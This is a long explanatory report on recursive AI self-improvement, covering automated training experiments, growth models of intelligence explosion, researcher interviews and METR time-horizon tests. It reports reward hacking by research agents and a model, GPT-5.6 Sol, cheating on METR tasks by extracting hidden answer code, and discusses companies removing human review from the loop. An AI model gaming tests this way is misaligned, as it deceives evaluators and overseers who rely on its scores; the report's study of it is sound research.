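The five levels come from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper that Yi Duan and colleagues posted in September 2026. It had 35 authors, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), and had not been peer-reviewed when Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* covered it in October. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robotics paper, describes the scale as running from executing improvements to improving how improvements are made. People still lead development at the lower levels. Duan and colleagues don't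 claim that the route is clear. IBTimes UK's *'The Last AI Built by Humans'* (2026) reports that they point to limited computing power and unresolved safety problems.

The three schemes line up roughly like this:

| Division of work | Anthropic's stages | Validation in the survey | The five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work with some help | Chatbots supply snippets | Human in the loop | Lower levels, where people lead |
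| AI does much of the work, and people set the direction | Coding agents, then autonomous agents | Human on the loop | Middle levels, where AI does more of the development |
| AI does all of it | Closing the loop | Closed loop | Top level, where AI improves the process of improvement |

On both scales, human involvement shrinks from the top row to the bottom one, and the survey places most of the published research at Anthropic's two agent stages. The scales differ in the bottom row. Anthropic's last stage requires AI to build its successor, which it could do by a method that never changes, while the top level of the Chinese scale requires the method itself to improve. A laboratory could therefore lose its human check at Anthropic's last stage without any of the acceleration that people associate with recursive self-improvement.

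### A-Evolve-Training

Two experiments from 2026 come close to the bottom row in different ways. Shi and colleagues at Amazon automated the post-training of Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model from the chip company Nvidia. They entered the results in a public Nvidia competition in which models solve logic puzzles.

The system ran for four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight identical agents started from the same training code, which people had checked. One agent reproduced the baseline to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data. The agents launched their own training runs and fixed their own bugs. Another agent then collected the evidence, and a "meta agent" rewrote the search plan for the next round under fixed rules that it couldn't edit.

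| Round | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply, mainly by training on equation puzzles, the model's weakest area, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The system then tried giving equations less weight. Its internal score on them fell, but the leaderboard score didn't. For round 4, the meta agent told the other agents to look for changes that might lower the internal score while improving the leaderboard score.

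Shi and colleagues are partly right to regard this reversal as a discovery, since the system changed what it counted as evidence. But the fixed rules already required the meta agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. People had anticipated the general problem, and the system found where it occurred and what to do about it.

The experiment has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It was one campaign with one model on one benchmark, and a rise from 0.85 to 0.86 could be partly noise. The same system also ran on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but those runs had no human entry for comparison, so they show only that the process completes. The loop was also not fully recursive, because each round began from the original training code and the improved Nemotron model did not become one of the agents doing the research.

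### An agent that improves research agents

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system designed to improve an AI research agent. The researchers work at Weco AI, a company that builds such agents. AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent tries to improve a piece of code on a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

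The outer loop grades each new version on a set of AI research tasks. The inner agent sees one set of scores while it works, and hidden data determine its grade:

g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here a is the agent, T is the number of tasks, and each r is the score on hidden data for the solution the agent chose to submit for that task. The system keeps a rewrite only if its grade g beats the best so far. Every version has the same budget, so an agent can't get a better grade by spending more.

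Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven, including a new search strategy and better ways of managing memory. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which had no counterpart in the tasks used for selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on all four. An earlier version from the same run beat the final agent on two of them, so the later rewrites did not improve results on every benchmark. On a separate set of tasks, the agents' rate of reward hacking (raising the measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure) fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent.

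The underlying language models stayed fixed throughout. In the main run, the outer agent, which was Weco's human-designed agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, also stayed fixed while it produced a series of better research agents. In the paper's most direct test of recursion, Srikanth and colleagues put one of these research agents in charge of the outer loop to find out whether the better agents were also better improvers. It produced rewrites that the system accepted, but the test was inconclusive because the results were too noisy to distinguish it from the human-designed agent, and more runs were too expensive.

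### Better scores and better systems

Any loop that keeps whatever scores highest can raise its scores without improving anything. Suppose eight versions of a model are equally good, and each measured score includes a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring version will score about 1.4 points above its true level on average, so a developer who keeps it will record progress that didn't happen. With 99 versions, the average gap is about 2.5 points.

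Averaging over more runs doesn't fix a flawed test. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

The usual remedy is to judge the final system on tasks that played no part in selection. AIDE² meets this standard because it was evaluated on four outside benchmarks. A-Evolve-Training is a less clear case. Shi and colleagues call its leaderboard score "held-out", but the system fetched that score every round and used it to decide what to try next. The resulting overfitting may be small, since studies of similar past competitions found less overfitting than the theoretical worst case.

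Chen and colleagues distinguish product claims, which concern the final system, from process claims, which concern how it was improved. Even a fair test of the final system doesn't show whether the improvement process works as claimed. To show that a loop has produced a better improver, they propose a swap test, in which researchers give the old and new improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compare what each produces. Without a common starting point, the new improver may look better only because it started with a better system.

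Researchers rarely test under equal conditions whether a new version of a system is better than the old one at making improvements. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% reported results on tasks that weren't used for selection, and 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the full loop. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only four compared the old and new improvers from identical starting points on equal budgets. The other 22 improvers may have been better than the old ones, but readers can't tell from the evidence reported. The sample comes from a single preprint server, and a smaller sample coded by hand gave lower figures for unused tasks (45%) and reruns (14%).

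*Compile Once, Run Cheap* compared an improvement loop with independent attempts that cost the same, using AI agents that wrote programs for simulated robots. In each round, one agent repaired the previous program, and another wrote a new one from scratch without seeing the earlier attempts. On hidden test layouts, the repaired program won 26 of 34 rounds. The new programs varied widely, from 4 successes out of 45 to 44 out of 45 within one campaign. When the comparison used only the best program from each side, repair won five campaigns and rewriting won three. Building on earlier work made each round more reliable, but several independent attempts often included one that was just as good.

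### Is this new?

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, raised the more basic objection in Live Science that feedback-driven improvement is decades old. Evolutionary algorithms, which generate variants, score them and keep the best, date to the 1960s. The outer loop of AIDE² selects its agents in much the same way.

Shi and colleagues answer a version of this objection. They compare their system with AutoML, an established practice in which software tunes a machine-learning system by searching through settings that people have listed in advance. Their agents edit the training code and data, so they can try changes that nobody listed, such as a different program for mixing the data. The distinction from AutoML is fair, but it is a weaker reply to Bentley, because researchers have been evolving whole programs since at least the 1990s. A more convincing difference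 is that language models can read the results of earlier trials and propose a change for a reason, while older methods relied heavily on random variation. This matters a great deal when each trial takes days or weeks.

Duan and colleagues also distinguish systems that use what they learn in one round to direct the next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the stricter criterion of whether a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Hyperagents meet this criterion by design, but ordinary feedback under a fixed rule does not.

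A rewritten method can meet the criterion without being any better, and the evidence so far mostly favours Bentley on this point. *Dalek* cites the scarcity of swap tests and a 2026 comparison between agents that rewrite their harnesses and agents that use more computing on each problem. On equal budgets, the agents that rewrote their harnesses did not consistently do better, and their gains carried over only partly to new tasks.

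## When self-improvement would speed itself up

Even if a swap test showed that each new improver was better than the one before, progress could still slow down, because the difficulty of finding further improvements might grow faster than the improvers' ability to find them. Economists who study research have a standard way to compare these two effects.

### The condition

Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much work a fixed set of computers can do with it. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the growth rate of a technology depends on two things. More research effort raises it, though usually less than proportionally, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ (lambda) measures this return, doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, with λ at most 1. But ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β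 (beta) measures this, each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^β. Putting the two together:

growth rate of S = k × (research effort)^λ × S^(−β)

Here k is a constant. If people do all the research and their number stays the same, the growth rate falls as S rises. Now suppose AI systems do the research instead, on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to S:

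growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. If they are equal, S grows exponentially at a constant rate. The table uses an assumed first doubling time of six months and illustrative values of λ − β.

| λ − β | Each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.7 years |
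| 0.1 | 93% | 3.7 years |
| 0 | 100% | 5 years |
| −0.1 | 107% | 7 years |

Crossing the threshold may have only a modest effect. With λ − β at 0.1, the thousandfold improvement arrives about 15 months earlier than it would at a constant rate.

If the shrinking continued forever, though, infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven and a half years, and S would become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects this. The equation could describe progress well for a while and then fail as the software approached some limit. The paper also shows that S can reach infinity in finite time only if the time each trip around the loop takes shrinks towards zero. If every generation of AI takes at least a month to build, growth may still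 be faster than exponential, but S can't become infinite by any particular date.

S measures efficiency, so strictly speaking the derivation describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers. Forethought treats this result as roughly a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### The recursive reproduction number

An epidemic grows while each infected person infects more than one other. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences defines a similar number for improvements to AI:

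R = χ × a / σ

In this formula, a is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that potential gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system. The term σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and when R is below 1, its effect fades.

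This is the same threshold as before if capability means the logarithm of S. Then χ × a corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R equals λ/β and exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. Separating χ from a is useful because a laboratory can waste much of what its AI systems produce. Suppose a is 1.2 and σ is 0.8. If every gain reaches the next system, R is 1.5. If half are lost because nobody has time to test them, R is 0.75 and the loop slows down.

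R doesn't determine how fast AI improves. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing R, so rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for R to be above 1. The length of the development cycle also limits the speed, because an early advantage can multiply by at most R in each cycle, however much research a laboratory does in that time. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the advantage can grow by at most half every six months.

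Burtsev also simulated the period between human-level and superhuman AI. The period lasted 72 years without feedback, 53 years with feedback so weak that R never reached 1, and less than half a year with the strongest feedback he tried. He chose most of the inputs for illustration, so the durations mean little, but the weak-feedback simulation shows that feedback can shorten the period by nearly two decades without amplifying itself.

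R can also change. In these simulations, χ rises as AI systems improve, and σ rises as a research approach runs out of ideas, so acceleration can stop on its own until someone finds a new approach. R can be above 1 for the industry even when it is below 1 at every company, because companies learn from each other's improvements. A company that found its own loop to be safely below the threshold might therefore still be part of an industry-wide loop that exceeds it.

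### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to quantify a condition of this kind. Its lead author works at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The paper is about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

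Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In the basic version, acceleration sustains itself if

e₁ + (e₂ × e₃) > 1

where e₁ is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate at which researchers find new improvements, e₂ is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and e₃ is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. In the simpler model above, e₁ is 1 − β and e₂ × e₃ is λ, which again gives λ > β.

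A fuller version also accounts for the compute researchers need for experiments and for running their AI assistants, and for the training compute and data that capability also depends on. A shortage of any of these, or of human labour, can weaken the feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort, including compute, also triples. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

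The observed figure is below the 15% threshold. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and the paper says even this is very likely too high. Reaching 15% per point would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

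The paper concludes that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding with AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That figure measures how much OpenAI uses AI and only indirectly how much it gains from it. The latest models could also be contributing more per point than the 9% suggests, because that number is an average since early 2025.

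The conclusion depends heavily on poorly measured inputs. The paper cites one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the observed 9% would exceed it. But research effort may have grown much faster than threefold since companies began running large numbers of coding agents, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration "very rough", and it is probably more useful as a list of what companies should measure than as evidence of whether they have passed the threshold.

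### What slows the loop down

Experiments already use most research compute. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. A laboratory with ten times as many AI researchers but the same computers might mostly have more experiments waiting to run. Attempts to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for scarce compute have been inconclusive.

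Training sets a minimum length for each cycle. An AI researcher may think of an improvement in minutes, but if testing it requires a full three-month training run, the next generation is at least three months away.

Hardware takes longer still, because someone has to make the chips, build the data centre and connect the power. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined growth of about elevenfold a year. If hardware stopped growing, only the threefold growth from algorithms would remain, and software would have to improve much faster to keep the overall pace. It might not be able to, because some algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping because there wouldn't be enough compute to exploit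 them.

More capable AI earns more money to spend on hardware, which could eventually sustain acceleration even if software alone couldn't. But that loop is slower, and it depends on the cooperation of outsiders. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The steps that AI can't yet do become more important as the others get faster. If a fraction f of the work runs s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by

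1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If 80% of the work runs ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the whole would run only five times faster. Raising the automated share to 95% at the original tenfold speed gives a speed-up of about 6.9, so automating more of the hard steps helps more than making the easy ones instant. The formula somewhat underestimates the speed-up because it assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. A laboratory could design its research around the slow steps, for example by running many quick simulations before each slow experiment.

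The same arithmetic applies to software. If two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI systems cut one of them to a hundredth of what it used, the whole run still needs about half its original compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve becomes the main constraint. They also think that, in the near term, acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities, such as optimising code with a clear score, than across the board.

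### Could software alone be enough?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that software could overcome these brakes. They imagine AI systems that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and they assume the amount of hardware stays fixed. Soon after such systems exist, a company could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers, so progress would jump at first. Whether it then kept accelerating would depend on λ and β.

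Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but past growth gives their ratio. If software has been improving at a constant rate, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the first equation above, this means λ × (growth rate of effort) = β × (growth rate of S), so λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The cost of running one halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins shrank. They estimated that efficiency doubles about every six months. Using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort,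 they judged that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts λ/β above 1. If so, AI systems that fully automated AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, extends the model to include the initial speed-up and the distance to the ultimate limits of software.

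Counting only researchers as effort favours this conclusion, because compute for experiments also grew. According to a forum summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, if compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total effort by only about a quarter. The effective return to adding researchers then falls about threefold, to below 1, and the explosion doesn't happen. Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question with experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams.

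Eth and Davidson consider the objections that compute is scarce and training is slow. They reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same computers could run more of them as software improved. This is plausible for research that works at small scale, but less so where only large runs can show whether an idea works.

François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, made a more general objection in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its situation and that our environment, rather than our brains, currently limits what we can do. A cleverer brain in the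 same environment would therefore gain less than one might expect. In the interview transcribed as AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement real but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His example is science, which builds on its own results and, in his view, doesn't progress exponentially.

The comparison with science is only partly convincing, because a discovery in physics doesn't normally create more physicists. In the scenario that Eth and Davidson describe, better software directly increases the number of researchers, and this link could make λ matter more than β. Chollet's point about bottlenecks is stronger. In the terms used here, he predicts that any rise in R above 1 will be brief, as the limiting factor moves from coding to experiments, then to chips or data. He may well be right, but a prediction about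 particular bottlenecks doesn't justify the word "impossibility". It also leaves open how much AI will have improved by the time the bottlenecks take effect. *From AGI to ASI* similarly says that frictions usually bend this kind of growth into an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows where the bend will come.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics (five of them PhD students), and five came from the rest of industry and from non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, what that would look like, whether companies would release such systems, and the risks and possible safeguards.

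Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They usually argued that it would amplify other risks and that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, which is close to premise 3. Seventeen expected AI systems to progress from coding assistants to autonomous developers. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 doubted on technical grounds that growth would be explosive. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

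Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers cited the rapid progress they had seen first-hand. Sceptics replied that companies that depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate. One academic said that raising such scenarios could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The sample probably overstates how worried AI researchers are in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had written about self-improvement or because an earlier participant had recommended them, and 14% agreed to be interviewed. Several of the published counts come from answers that Claude sorted into categories. The interviews are better evidence of why informed people disagree than of how many hold each view. They also took place before the use of coding agents grew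 rapidly in 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### Speed and control

Field and colleagues gave participants a definition of an intelligence explosion in which the process, past a certain point, "no longer requires human intervention". This combines acceleration with independence from people. The condition for acceleration, λ > β, compares the return to research with the difficulty of finding ideas and does not specify who approves the next step. Burtsev points out that χ can be high while people remain heavily involved, as long as they evaluate and integrate the AI systems' work efficiently. Acceleration could then occur with a human check at every cycle. It could also fail to occur at the last stage of Anthropic's continuum, where agents train their successors, if λ were below β.

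In the equations, human approval is only a delay. If a review takes two weeks, no cycle can be shorter than two weeks, and by Forethought's result growth can't become infinite by any particular date. The human check therefore slows self-improvement, and it takes up a larger share of each cycle as everything else speeds up. In the example where 80% of the work runs ten times faster, the remaining 20% takes up about 71% of the new total time. If much of that is people reading and approving changes, cutting those reviews is an obvious way for a company in a race to save time. One professor told Field and colleagues that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

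Unlike a shortage of chips, the two-week review ends only if somebody decides to end it. A company that kept it would still have its human check however much its software improved between reviews, as long as the reviewers could still understand what they were approving.

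## Tests of how much research a model can do alone

A company that dropped its two-week reviews would be relying on AI systems to do sound research unsupervised. Outside researchers have several ways to test whether the systems could do that. The best-known test, from METR, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### From a task to a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

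1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a few very slow attempts don't distort much. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times. An automatic check marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and people review the attempts that look like cheating.
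3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to sixteen.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is easiest to use in the form of odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^b

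Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success.

In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. On the fitted curve, the odds of success are (h/t)^b, where h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and b sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the 50% horizon is about 10.7 times the 80% horizon, so 10.7^b = 4 and b is about 0.585. For a 16-hour task, h/t is about 0.30, which gives odds of 0.30^0.585, or about 0.5. The curve therefore predicts that Opus 4.5 would complete about one in three 16-hour tasks.

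This curve is shallow, since each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only a third. The model can therefore do some tasks well beyond its horizon, but it also fails one in five of the tasks that take a person 27 minutes. Extending the curve to a 99% success rate gives tasks of about seven seconds. That number isn't reliable, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Still, the curve shows that a horizon of nearly five hours doesn't mean people could leave the model alone with five-hour tasks.

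Retrying a task helps less than a model's average success rate suggests, because attempts at the same task aren't independent. If they were, a model with a success rate of one in three would succeed at least once in three attempts about 70% of the time. But on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so retrying helps only with the rest. Retrying also helps only if the successful attempt can be identified. METR's tasks come with an automatic check, but in most research a person has to check the results.

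The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and METR warns against reading it as the length of time a model can work unsupervised. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The professionals also start each task without prior knowledge of the project, as a new employee would, so a person who already knew the project would often need less time.

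### Why the measure reached its ceiling

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. The tasks soon became too short to test the models well. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

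If a model passes nearly every short task, its results on the few long ones determine where the curve crosses 50%. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, raised this objection to the result for Opus 4.5. A few successes on tasks of eight hours or more, through luck or overfitting, could lift a model's horizon even if it still did poorly on tasks of two to four hours. In another forum discussion, *METR Time Horizons*, commenters observed that 50% horizons had recently grown faster than 80% horizons, although the two had previously moved together. One suspected that noise was inflating the 50% figures.

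Cheating made the problem worse. METR (2026) defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

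| An attempt that involved cheating counts as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| A success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first value is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This value understates the model's ability if the model cheated on tasks that it could have solved honestly. The last value measures how often the model satisfies the scoring program, which is probably close to what a laboratory would get if it let the model work unsupervised with an automatic score. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. It also makes the model look better than it is if the model cheated mostly where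 it was stuck.

METR considers none of the three values robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and development, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That is a sensible fallback, but the independent evaluation therefore relied partly on the developer's figures.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. The leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures are from The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). They are consistent with METR's April report on the MirrorCode benchmark, where agents could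 complete some coding tasks that take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program.

Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by the models and considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on tasks with checkable answers can therefore keep growing while the models' judgement stays poor.

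### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents' judgement over a whole project. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was finished but not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer and the graders have spent months on the same question.

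The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other aimed to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was trained on. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, along with $3,000 of model use, paid access to GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) and the open web.

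On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the first agent-written paper a 2 (reject) and the second a 1 (strong reject).

The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing GPU machines and reviewed the literature, although the researchers had to patch a bug in the agent software. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents gave up on them too quickly. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and then argued that no approach of this kind could work, which Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, called "a huge leap".

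An AI reviewer in the set-up rejected every draft it saw and raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The two agents responded by adding caveats rather than starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The rejections are therefore only weak evidence that an AI reviewer could take over the human reviewer's job.

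Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers had asked 12 collaborators for predictions. The median prediction was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept, and nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The engineering result went against what most of those who answered expected, which makes it slightly easier to believe that the researchers reported what they found.

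The comparison with people is loose because the original authors had months and far more computing, and no human team was tested with a six-day limit. However, the graders mainly objected to the choice of data and experiments, which more time would not necessarily have improved. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a better dataset, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and again produced no original contribution.

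### Training an assistant from a base model

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents, each running on a different model, the more practical job of turning the same base model into a useful assistant. A base model has been through pre-training but not post-training. The one used here, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, kept writing past the point where it should have stopped. The agents chose the data and wrote or adapted the training code themselves, whereas those in A-Evolve-Training had started from training code that people had checked.

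In the first stage, which began on 29 September 2026, each agent had up to six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 of model use. In the second, each agent received the votes people had cast on its assistant in blind comparisons, and had three more days and 500 GPU-hours to improve the assistant.

The researchers compared the results with Nvidia's own assistant, built from the same base model:

progress = 100 × (agent's score − base score) / (Nvidia's score − base score)

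If the base model scores 20 on a test, Nvidia's assistant scores 60 and the agent's assistant scores 50, progress is 75%. Huang and colleagues report the median progress across 12 tests. They also convert the human votes into ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Best median progress (GPT-6 Astra) | 76% | 87% |
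| Best agent-trained assistant and Nvidia's, adjusted for length and formatting | 1,095 and 1,094 | 1,061 and 1,054 |
| The same without adjustment | 1,161 and 1,182 | 1,053 and 1,134 |

All ten agents produced a working assistant, though the other nine made only 32% to 57% progress in the first stage. Using more compute didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its assistant to two that had taken about 1,000 GPU-hours each.

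Nvidia was free to use a much larger budget than the agents had, which makes its assistant a demanding reference. But Huang and colleagues made it easier to match by switching off its extended reasoning, because most of the agents' assistants answered without it. With reasoning off, it scored 21.7 on a mathematics competition, while an agent-trained assistant that did reason at length scored 66.7. As in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, no human team worked under the agents' conditions. The 76% is therefore a share of the distance to one product in one setting, not a measure of the agent's skill relative to a human team's. Each agent also ran only once.

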